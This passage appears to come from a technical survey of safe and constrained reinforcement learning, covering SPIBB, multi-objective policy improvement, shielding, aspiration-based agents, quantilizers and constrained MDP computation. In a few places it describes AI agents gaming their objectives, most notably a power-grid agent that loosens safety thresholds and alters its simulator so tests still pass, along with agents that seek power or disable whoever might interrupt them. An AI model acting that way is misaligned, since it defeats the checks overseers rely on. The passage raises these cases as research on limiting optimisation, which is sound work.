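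Laroche and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions over many steps. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often the data contains each action in each state. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the reference. The remaining probability goes to the best of the well-tested actions. Suppose the reference chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is rare in the data. The new policy then keeps the third at 0.2 and gives 0.8 to whichever of the first two looks better.

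They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where the reference had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, repeating each experiment 100,000 times with new data. Ordinary learning improved on the reference on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, because an action seen once or twice could look good by luck. A method that optimised for the worst plausible model did even worse, because it stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never went to the goal. One version of SPIBB outperformed the reference even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs.

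In theory, SPIBB has a high probability of performing at least as well as the reference policy, to within a tolerated error. For this grid, with a tolerated error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theoretical threshold N is about 8 million observations for each action in each state, but a threshold of 20 was enough in the tests.

Later work relaxes the method. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the sharp threshold with a limit on the total departure from the reference that gives more weight to changes in poorly tested actions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove that guarantees are still possible when the reference is unknown and has to be estimated from the records, as when the reference is how human doctors make decisions. *Data-Efficient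 Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the model to try to reduce the data needed.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) applies the approach to neural networks that learn by acting. The reference is the learner's latest policy, and each update has to stay close to it. In theory, this makes every update an improvement. On a standard set of Atari games, the method matched or exceeded the performance of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

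### No loss on any objective

All these methods compare a single reward. Satija and colleagues compare several objectives at once and require that

P(Jₖ(π) > Jₖ(π_ref) − τ for every objective k) > 1 − δ,

where Jₖ is the expected total for objective k and τ is a small tolerated error. Here δ expresses statistical confidence and is not a risk limit. With δ = 0.1, there may be up to a 10% chance, given the data, that the new policy is worse than the reference on at least one objective. The probability that a run ends in failure is a different quantity, and one would include it as an objective of its own.

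The user chooses among the qualifying policies by giving each objective a weight. The separate floors on each objective protect against badly chosen weights. A single floor on the weighted sum would not, because a gain of 5 on one objective could offset a loss of 4 on another.

Satija and colleagues offer two algorithms. H-OPT applies the lower bounds of Thomas and colleagues to each objective separately, dividing δ among them. S-OPT builds on the soft version of SPIBB. In every state, it solves a small linear programme that maximises the weighted value under two kinds of constraint:

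- Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)| ≤ ε, where e(s, a) is larger for actions with less data. This keeps the policy near the reference where the evidence is weak.
- For each objective, the average advantage of the new policy's actions must be at least zero. The advantage of an action is the estimated gain from taking it once and then following the reference, compared with following the reference throughout.

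The second constraint is stricter than necessary because it applies in every state. It excludes a policy that loses a little in one state and gains much more in another.

The proven bound on the loss is ε/(1 − γ) times the largest possible value of a policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, as in some of the tests, the bound is ten times that value, so it guarantees nothing useful. The main evidence for S-OPT is therefore its test results.

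The first results come from 100 random grid worlds of 10 × 10 cells. The agent has to reach the opposite corner quickly while avoiding pits. It loses a point for each action it takes in a pit, but the run continues. The reference policies ranged from almost random to nearly optimal, and the datasets contained from 10 to 2,000 runs. Satija and colleagues counted a failure whenever the new policy was slower than the reference policy or spent more time in pits.

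Maximising only the weighted sum often failed, however much data there was. Adding just the advantage constraints helped with large data sets but not with small ones, where the advantage estimates were unreliable. S-OPT and H-OPT kept the failure rate below the permitted 10% for every amount of data. With well-tuned settings, S-OPT gained more than H-OPT from the same number of runs. Loosening the limit on departures from the reference policy made failures more frequent.

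### Treating sepsis

Satija and colleagues also applied their algorithms to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The second objective discourages unusual treatment by assigning a penalty of 10 to every choice that occurs fewer than ten times in the training data for that type of patient. A good policy has a high survival return and a low rare-treatment return.

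| Weights (survival, common treatment) | Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| 1, 0 | Plain weighted objective | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| 1, 0 | S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| 1, 1 | Plain weighted objective | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| 1, 1 | S-OPT | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| 0, 1 | Plain weighted objective | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | S-OPT | 76.07 | 0.07 |

Satija and colleagues calculated all the figures for the new policies from records of what the clinicians did, so they are off-policy estimates. No patient received these treatments, and Satija and colleagues warn against treating the policies as ready for use. The estimates also look too high. If we ignore discounting, a survival return of 97.68 means that about 99% of patients survive, compared with about 82% under the clinicians. It is hard to believe that different doses of fluids and vasopressors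 would prevent more than nine deaths in ten.

With all the weight on survival, the plain method doubles the rare-treatment return, while S-OPT stays slightly better than the clinicians on both objectives. With all the weight on common treatment, the plain method does worse than the clinicians on survival, but S-OPT does not. With equal weights, both methods meet both floors, and the plain method scores slightly better. The floors therefore help only when the weights are wrong, though Satija and colleagues say the weights are rarely right.

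In the table, S-OPT also appears to have missed a better policy when maximising survival alone. It found a policy with a survival return of 66.11, but its policy for equal weights meets both floors and has a survival return of 86.77. The reason may be the tuning, which can let the policy depart further from the clinicians for some weights than for others. A user who tried only the weights for survival alone would wrongly conclude that the floors leave almost no room for improvement.

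In 722 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians most often give no vasopressors. A policy trained on survival alone recommends vasopressors in 562 of those states, and S-OPT with equal weights recommends them in 93. When Satija and colleagues removed every choice seen fewer than 100 times, the plain method's survival return fell to 11.26. With a cost for rare treatments instead of a ban, their own method reached 86.75.

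The second objective measures agreement with clinicians and measures harm only indirectly. If a common treatment is harmful, the cost and the floor discourage it only through its effect on survival.

Technology companies make similar comparisons with several floors. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) chooses which users should receive text messages, to keep more users without letting "guardrail" outcomes such as message costs get much worse than under the current policy. Each guardrail can have its own permitted percentage loss. The method adds noise to the choice of policy, which makes it possible to select and test policies on the same data. It found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other approaches. It covers only single decisions, where one message does not affect later situations.

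### When the reference is poor or unsafe

A new policy that only has to match a bad reference may be almost as bad. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes this objection to SPIBB, which copies the reference wherever data are scarce and so depends on the reference being safe there. SPIBB's guarantee covers reward relative to the reference and does not limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

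A poor reference also makes caution less useful. In random models with a bad reference, Laroche and colleagues found that ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small data sets, because almost any change improved on the reference. With a very good reference, SPIBB was the only method whose worst results stayed acceptable. Matching a reference is therefore most useful when the current policy is already good.

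Galesloot and colleagues add an absolute safety requirement. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The method uses the data to compute a range for every transition probability, then computes the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state after each action. A shield removes actions for which this probability is too high, and SPIBB chooses among the rest. In most tests on four benchmark problems, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both the average and the worst results.

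Such a shield needs a lot of data to allow an action. If an action led to failure in 2 of 100 recorded cases, the 99.9% confidence interval for its failure probability extends up to about 0.21. Lowering that upper limit to 0.05 at the same observed rate would require about 4,200 cases.

The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. With a limit of 5%, it could permit five actions in a row that each have a 4% chance of failure, for a total risk of over 18%. Leaving out past risks makes the shield easier to compute, but weaker than a risk limit on the whole run.

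*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) instead selects only the safe runs from a mixed set of records and trains the new policy to imitate them. If a fifth of the runs come from an expert who never incurs a cost, the chance of having no safe run among 50 is about 1 in 70,000. In the paper's example, every step of a safe run is a safe action, but where failure depends on chance, some safe runs include risky actions that happened not to cause failure. Nine in ten trips on Short avoid the ditch, so selecting the successful trips would keep most examples of the most dangerous route.

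The reference can also drift. If each new policy may earn up to 10% less than the last and then becomes the reference, the floor can fall to 59% of its original level after five updates. Keeping the original reference prevents this, as does requiring each new policy to earn at least as much as the current reference.

Copying both thresholds from the reference policy also preserves its balance between reward and risk. If the vehicle now takes Short, no other policy earns 10, so the only acceptable policy is to keep taking Short. A risk limit of 0.05 would rule out Short, but someone would then have to decide how much reward to give up.

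## Aim at an acceptable range and maximise nothing

All the approaches so far assume that the reward measures what people want, but a reward function is usually only a designer's approximation of that. An agent that maximises it tends to find the cases where the approximation is wrong, so some researchers treat reward as a requirement to meet but not exceed.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator that can produce three outputs. Its reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score.

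| Output | Usual probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use the reward looks sound, because it ranks output 1 above output 2 and output 3 rarely appears. The average acceptability is 0.743. If the generator maximises the reward, it always produces output 3, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

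*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when such errors become disastrous. Its example is a software agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would leave the grid roughly as it was.

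Their main theorem shows that a reward function must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's true preferences to be safe when a very capable agent maximises it. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which such an agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is larger when pursuing an arbitrary goal gives a worse result. If an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 and the safety threshold is 0.5, D is about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the reward function then needs at least 2.3 million bits.

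That is only about 290 kilobytes, so the theorem does not always imply an impossible task. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for the software agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer may need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the requirement could still be enormous.

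Under a mild condition, limited optimisation of some imperfect reward provably does better than acting without any knowledge. The proof does not show how much optimisation is right in a given case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point pursuing a flawed measure starts to do harm, and calls for a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.

SatisfIA, a research project that includes Dima's co-author Jobst Heitzig, goes further. In *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction*, its members doubt that any function of the state of the world is safe for a very capable agent to maximise. People disagree about values, nobody has written them down completely, and it may be impossible to check that an agent follows a function complicated enough to represent them. The members call their work exploratory and treat the ban on maximising as a working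 hypothesis.

### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

An agent with a reward floor can still maximise reward. With a floor of 7, the vehicle may take Short and earn 10. A ceiling of 7.5 alone rules out Short but allows the vehicle to stay parked. A range from 7 to 7.5 excludes both. An exact target is a range of zero width.

*Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* shows that an agent with a correct model can meet an exact target for its expected total whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can achieve. It can do this by choosing at random, with the right probability, between the policy that minimises the expected total and the one that maximises it. This would be a terrible method, because an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial average temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.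 The vehicle could meet a target of 7 by taking Short with probability 0.7 and otherwise staying parked, at a risk of 0.07.

The post's own algorithm avoids extremes where it can. In the post's example, a robot that shops for apples can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which reaches the market before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys three or six apples. The expected number of apples is therefore 0 if it stays at home, between 3 and 6 if it walks, and between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport.

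Suppose the target is 2.5. If the robot considers staying and walking, it aims for the nearest achievable values, 0 and 3, and walks with probability 5/6. If it considers staying and public transport, it takes public transport for certain, because 2.5 lies between 2 and 4. If it then reaches the market, it aims for 3.75, which is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, just as 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. The overall average is 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5.

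### Several totals at once

Dima and colleagues extend this method to d different totals, which they call evaluation metrics. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. **State what is acceptable.** The user gives an aspiration set, a convex polytope of acceptable expected totals. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.
2. **Define what is possible.** Each state has a feasibility set, which contains every combination of expected future totals that some policy can achieve from there. At the end of a run this set contains only zero. Working backwards, an action's feasibility set is the average of the sets of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, plus whatever the agent gains on the way. A state's set contains all mixtures of its actions' sets. All these sets are convex polytopes.
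3. **Simplify the shapes.** A polytope can have too many corners to handle, so the algorithm replaces it with a simplex, the simplest solid shape in d dimensions. For two metrics this is a triangle. Its d + 1 corners are the expected totals of d + 1 deterministic policies. The algorithm picks a feasible point in the aspiration set and looks for policies in different directions from it until d + 1 of them surround it.
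4. **Pass the aspiration from the state to an action.** The agent freely picks one candidate action. It also picks one candidate for each corner of the simplex, from the actions that lead towards that corner. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set to where the action can achieve it, and shrinks the set if it does not fit. A linear programme then finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average within the original aspiration set, while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
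5. **Pass the aspiration from the action to the next state.** The agent draws an action and observes the new state. It places the centre of the new aspiration set at the same relative position in the new state's simplex as the old centre had in the action's simplex, and again shrinks the set to fit. It then returns to step 4.

Dima and colleagues call the policies in step 3 reference policies, but they need not be policies that anyone uses. Steps 4 and 5 both keep the average within the aspiration set, so the expected totals will be acceptable if the model is correct.

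As a side effect, shrinking the set narrows the agent's range, so an agent that starts with only a reward floor may later aim for less than the maximum. Cutting off only the parts that do not fit would preserve more freedom, but it can add up to d + 1 new faces at every step, and the number of corners may become very large.

### Reward and risk as an aspiration set

Since risk is an expected total, the cost of 1 for failure can serve as one metric. With reward as the other, a user can ask for

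7 ≤ J(π) ≤ 7.5 and 0 ≤ ρ(π) ≤ 0.05.

Without the upper limit on reward, this is problem C with r = 7 and δ = 0.05. The upper limit makes no difference for the vehicle, because no policy with a risk of at most 0.05 has an expected reward above 7.5. An upper limit of 7.2 would rule out some policies.

The vehicle's triangle of achievable risk and reward pairs can serve as the simplex. If the vehicle's free choice is Middle, which meets both requirements, it can take Middle every time. If the free choice is Long, the linear programme assigns a probability of 0.75 to Long and 0.25 to Short, which is also the solution to problem B. If the free choice is Stay, the vehicle can take Stay with a probability of at most 0.1, with 0.5 for Long and 0.4 for Short. It then earns 7 at a risk of exactly 0.05.

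Dima and colleagues apply additional safety criteria to the free choice. One is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. Another is to avoid states with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. Dima and colleagues recommend making actions with better scores more likely, but not always taking the best one, which would be another form of maximising.

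These criteria are heuristics, and minimising disordering potential can favour bad outcomes. A vehicle stuck in a ditch has a disordering potential of zero, the lowest possible, because it can do nothing more. The criterion would therefore favour policies that end in the ditch if risk were not one of the metrics.

### Speed and limits

The preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions in the model. After that, the time to choose an action does not depend on the number of states. If the aspiration set is a simplex, this time grows linearly with the number of actions and at most with the fourth power of d, the number of metrics, so doubling d multiplies the bound by 16.

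The search for corner policies has no proven time limit, so Dima and colleagues tested it on random models with ten steps, two actions per state and about a million final states. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics, d, from one to eight. On average, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts, which means fewer than 17 for eight metrics. They also show one run on a 5 × 5 grid in which the aspiration set shrank smoothly to a point inside the original set. Neither test measures whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

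The algorithm needs a known, finite model in which no state can recur. In a task of fixed length, including the time in the state ensures that no state recurs, but a task with 1,000 states and 50 steps then needs up to 50,000 states. Agents that learn without a model have had mixed results. Dima and colleagues report promising early experiments with a single metric, but *Aspiration-based Q-learning* found that its methods worked well only in simple problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines.

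### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a different way to limit optimisation. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and draws at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-ranked action in the distribution.

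The appeal is a bound on harm that the reward function overlooks. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) ≥ 0 its unknown cost. Restricting the draw to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Therefore

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose that human drivers put the vehicle in a ditch on one trip in 500, a risk of 0.002. A quantilizer that chooses among their plans with q = 0.1 then has a risk of at most 0.02. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.05, q must be at least 0.04. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit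 costs in this way.

In the text generator example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 produces output 1 with probability 0.96 and output 3 with probability 0.04. Its average acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.743 in ordinary use and 0.4 under maximisation. With q = 0.05, average acceptability falls to 0.70, which is worse than not optimising. Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how rare the bad outputs are.

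The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes at every step. With q = 0.5 and ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead applies quantilization to whole policies, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the model.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with imitation and reward maximisation. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. The maximiser leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the best 1% of 3,835 recorded runs (about 38) did substantially better than a policy that imitated all of them. In a driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers also beat maximisation but did somewhat worse than imitation, although only the pinball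 game met the conditions of the theoretical guarantee.

That guarantee requires a limit on how far the stated reward can underestimate true performance. If the reward leaves out something good that the demonstrators do, a policy that favours high-reward actions may stop doing it. A contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter regards training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Unclaimed reward and harmful means

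If the reward is accurate, a ceiling wastes some of it. A vehicle that delivers medicine and stops at 7.5 when it could safely deliver more leaves patients without treatment. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce. The loss is small where having more is of little use, as with a household that needs 26 apples. Elsewhere, a ceiling is worth the loss only if there is real doubt about whether the reward is accurate at high values.

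A range can also permit harmful ways of reaching it. Suppose the text generator's average reward must be between 0.55 and 0.6. Producing outputs 2 and 3 equally often gives a reward of 0.56 but an acceptability of only 0.5. Producing output 1 with probability 0.6 and output 2 otherwise gives almost the same reward and an acceptability of 0.78. Similarly, an agent that has to make a fixed number of goods could still disable anyone who might interrupt it.

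Dima and colleagues answer that a range usually leaves many acceptable policies, so safety criteria can choose among them. They add that even a random choice is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But this holds only if harmful policies are rare among those that meet the target, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a reason for doubt. If keeping control of resources leaves many more outcomes open than giving it up, then most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping control. The analysis also covers quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution, but it may not apply to those that draw from a distribution based on human behaviour, which is not uniform.

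An agent that does not maximise could also build or hire one that does, since a maximiser can easily achieve the required minimum expected reward. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to delegate to a maximiser if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution. SatisfIA's members acknowledge the same problem for aspiration sets, and say that a rule against causing others to maximise is beyond the project's current scope.

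## When the formulations select the same policies

If the vehicle may randomise, a risk limit of 0.05 and a reward floor of 7.5 lead to the same mixture of Long and Short. For a known, finite model and randomised policies, the dispute between the two views is almost entirely about wording. It is about more than wording when the agent may not randomise, sees only part of its situation or has to learn, or when the model changes after someone has set the limit or floor.

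### Why the achievable pairs have no dents

A coin toss before the start reaches every risk and reward pair on the line between two policies, so the achievable pairs form a convex set. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the agent does not even have to remember the toss. Their unknowns are y(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For every unfinished state s, expected departures minus expected arrivals must equal the probability of starting there:

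Σₐ y(s, a) − Σ P(s | s′, a) · y(s′, a) = P(start in s),

where the second sum runs over all unfinished states s′ and their actions. The probability of reaching any final state is a weighted sum of these unknowns, and so is the expected reward. The linear programme therefore needs one unknown for each state and action, instead of one for each history. To turn a solution into a policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s.

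If both totals are discounted in the same way, a policy that uses the whole history cannot achieve any pair of totals that memoryless policies cannot. The pairs that memoryless policies achieve form a convex set. If a history-based policy reached a pair outside this set, a straight line would separate that pair from the set, so for some weights the policy would have a higher weighted sum than any memoryless policy. This is impossible because a weighted sum of the two totals is the total of a single reward, and some memoryless policy is always optimal for a single reward. If only the reward is discounted, the achievable pairs still form a convex set, but the agent may need memory to reach them.

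*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the frontier in more detail for endless tasks, where averages per step replace totals. Each corner is again a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. A policy on the edge between them therefore randomises only in that state. The probability of choosing each policy's action there depends on both the desired share of each policy and how often each visits the state. If the first policy visits it 20% of the time and the second 40%, an even blend of their averages requires the first policy's action with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3.

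The proof assumes that every policy has the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. This holds for a service that starts a new trip after each one finishes, but not for a vehicle that ends up permanently at its destination or in a ditch.

### The price of risk

Let R(δ) be the highest expected reward within the risk limit δ, and K(r) the lowest risk that meets the floor r. For the vehicle,

- R(δ) = 300δ up to δ = 0.02, then 5 + 50δ up to δ = 0.10, and 10 after that
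- K(r) = r/300 up to r = 6, then (r − 5)/50 up to r = 10, with no solution after that.

Up to a risk of 0.10 and a reward of 10, the two functions are inverses. This is because, whenever the best reward rises all the way up to the limit δ, a policy that solves problem A at δ also solves problem B with the floor R(δ). If another policy earned as much at a lower risk δ′, R(δ′) would equal R(δ), and the best reward would not have been rising up to δ.

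On the edge from Long to Short, expected reward rises by 50 units per unit of risk, or 0.5 per percentage point. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier found earlier. Its reciprocal, 1/50, is the multiplier of the reward floor.

When the limit is 0.02, Long's failure probability, tightening it loses reward at a rate of 300 and loosening it gains reward at a rate of 50. Any number from 50 to 300 is a valid multiplier at that limit, which is why Long is optimal for every penalty coefficient in that range. A limit above 0.10 has a multiplier of zero because the vehicle already earns the maximum reward.

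This equivalence can fail where the frontier ends in a flat or vertical line. If the vehicle could also work in the yard, earning 1 without risk, then working full time and working half time would both solve problem B with a reward floor of r = 0.5, since both have zero risk. Only full-time work would solve problem A with δ = 0. Similarly, if a reckless plan earned 10 at a risk of 0.15, it would tie with Short as a solution to problem A with δ = 0.2, but it would not solve problem B with r = 10.

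*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) accordingly proves only that every solution to B also solves A when the floor equals the best reward that problem A allows. A solution to A may not solve B, so solving B after A breaks ties in reward in favour of safety, though it requires solving one more programme. It would not help with the shortcut that earns 6.01 instead of 6, since that is not a tie.

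### Testing both requirements at once

With randomisation, problem C is no harder than A, because one can compute R(δ) and compare it with r. Etessami and colleagues show how to answer such achievability queries directly by adding one row to the linear programme for each requirement. The running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). Their method handles the probabilities of reaching several targets, and later work added expected rewards.

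Computing the frontier is easier here because failure ends the run. When reaching a target does not end the run, an agent may have to remember which targets it has already reached. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) notes that computing the frontier is then PSPACE-hard in general, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for PSPACE-hard problems.

Linear programmes become slow on large models. Forejt and colleagues instead solve a series of problems without constraints, each by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its successors. In terms of a penalty coefficient M, the procedure is:

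1. Find the policy with the highest reward and the one with the lowest risk, and put both on a list.
2. If some mixture of the listed policies meets both requirements, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, choose an M for which r − Mδ is higher than the score J − Mρ of every listed policy.
4. Find the policy with the highest score at this M. If its score is below r − Mδ, the answer is no, because any policy that met both requirements would score at least that much. If not, add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

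Suppose δ = 0.05 and r = 7, and the list starts with Short and Stay. A mixture of these that earns 7 has a risk of 0.07, which exceeds δ. At M = 100, a policy that met both requirements would score at least 7 − 5 = 2, while Short and Stay score 0. The best plan at this M is Long, which scores 4, so it joins the list. Mixing Long and Short with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 earns 7 at a risk of 0.04, which meets both requirements. The vehicle chooses between the two plans with one random draw before it sets out.

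With r = 9, the required score at M = 100 is 4. Long scores exactly 4, which doesn't show whether a policy can meet both requirements, so Long is added to the list. A mixture of Long and Short that earns 9 has a risk of 0.08. At M = 50, the required score is 6.5, but no plan scores more than 5, so no policy meets both requirements. The proof takes only a line to check, because it says that every policy's reward is at most 5 plus 50 times its risk.

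On Forejt and colleagues' benchmarks, their method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and could handle models more than ten times as large. The number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially in the worst case but was usually small. Computing the whole frontier is harder than answering one query. Etessami and colleagues construct models with only two objectives in which the number of corners on the frontier grows faster than any power of the number of states. They also prove that a close approximation of the frontier can be computed in polynomial time.

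*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) uses the multiplier λ on risk to speed up the search. Its solver, CARL, minimises one cost while keeping other costs within limits. In the vehicle example with δ = 0.05, this means giving each plan the line J + λ(0.05 − ρ) and finding the λ at which the highest line is lowest. The lines for Short and Stay cross at λ = 100, but the line for Long is higher there. The lines for Short and Long cross at λ = 50, where no other line is higher, so the multiplier is 50.

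CARL then collects every policy that is optimal when the penalty equals this multiplier, and solves for the mixing proportions that meet the limit exactly, here 0.375 for Short. This works because a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, so a mixture can be optimal only if every member is. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods.

Other recent work covers more kinds of models and objectives. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) estimates the frontier by sampling policies and simulating them, which suits models too large to analyse exhaustively. The estimate converges to a confidence band around the true frontier. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*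 (2026) adds constrained problems whose objective is a convex function of several totals.

### Without randomisation

If the vehicle may not randomise, a limit of 0.05 and a floor of 7.5 no longer select the same policy. The limit selects Middle, which earns 7, and the floor selects Short, which has more than twice Middle's risk. Problems A and B can still find the same four plans, but each plan is now the solution for a range of limits or floors, and reward no longer rises with risk at a constant rate. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.09 adds no reward, while raising it to 0.10 adds 3 units. Unlike Problems A and B, the penalty formulation can never select Middle.

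The computation also becomes harder. *Vulcan* cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that finding deterministic policies for constrained MDPs is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems for which none is known. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* shows that the problem can be hard even when nothing is random. In its example, an agent passes n items in a row, each with a value and a cost, and takes or skips each one while keeping the total cost within a budget. Finding the best policy is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If the budget applied only to the expected cost and the agent could randomise, the problem would be easy. The agent would choose items in descending order of value per unit of cost until the next one no longer fit, then take that one with the probability that uses up the remaining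 budget.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether a constrained MDP has any feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with no objective to optimize.

McMahan's approximation solves problem A by solving problem B. The agent keeps track of a demand, the expected reward it still has to earn. Suppose the demand is 7, an action immediately earns 1, and two next states are equally likely. The agent may assign them demands of 4 and 8, or any other pair with an average of at least 6. Among all such choices, it minimises the cost. There are too many possible demands to consider them all, so the algorithm rounds them down. Rounding can lose a small amount of reward, ε, but cannot push the cost over its limit.

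This also answers problem C for deterministic policies, unless the floor is within about ε of the best attainable reward. McMahan's method covers limits on the probability of entering a failure state, because that probability is an expected total, but not limits on the probability of overspending a budget. Its proven running-time bound is on the order of H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards are at most 1 per step. With ten steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

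Practical solvers search more efficiently instead. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, combine a logic solver with a probabilistic model checker. The logic solver fixes some of the policy's choices, and the model checker computes the best value that any completion of those choices could reach. If that value is too low, the solver discards all the completions at once. In the paper's small example, a beetle crossing a tiled floor must move in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour. The method can also find a policy that works in several possible environments, or prove that no decision tree of a given size does. It tests one expected total against one threshold, so problem C would need a second test.

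### Whether an agent should randomise

Randomisation increases the vehicle's reward by only 0.5 units. However, when the agent observes its state only partially, the best deterministic policy can have an arbitrarily worse expected reward than the best randomised policy, as *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* points out.

McMahan objects to randomised policies because people need to be able to predict what a system will do, giving the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Vulcan* adds that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and that mission planners can more easily interpret and repeat deterministic ones. The lane example is a strong objection to an agent that chooses at random at every step, but a weaker one to an agent that does so only once, before departure,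 because the car can then announce its route and keep to it. If the car also records the random choice, an investigator can repeat the trip.

A harder objection is that the limit holds only for someone who does not yet know the result of the draw. Once the draw selects Short, the vehicle faces a risk of 0.10, twice the limit, and a passenger who knows the result could reasonably refuse to go. This may be acceptable for cargo, whose owner cares about losses over many trips, but it is hard to justify to a passenger.

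An owner with many vehicles can get the same averages without randomising. If three of eight vehicles take Short and five take Long, the proportions are exactly optimal. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) builds on the result that deterministic policies suffice when states and actions are continuous. In such models, the state can replace the random draw. For example, a vehicle could take Short whenever the last digits of its load's weight fall in a certain range. This rule is deterministic but as arbitrary as a coin toss, so forbidding randomisation does not by itself ensure that a policy makes sense.

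### Hidden states, uncertain models and learners

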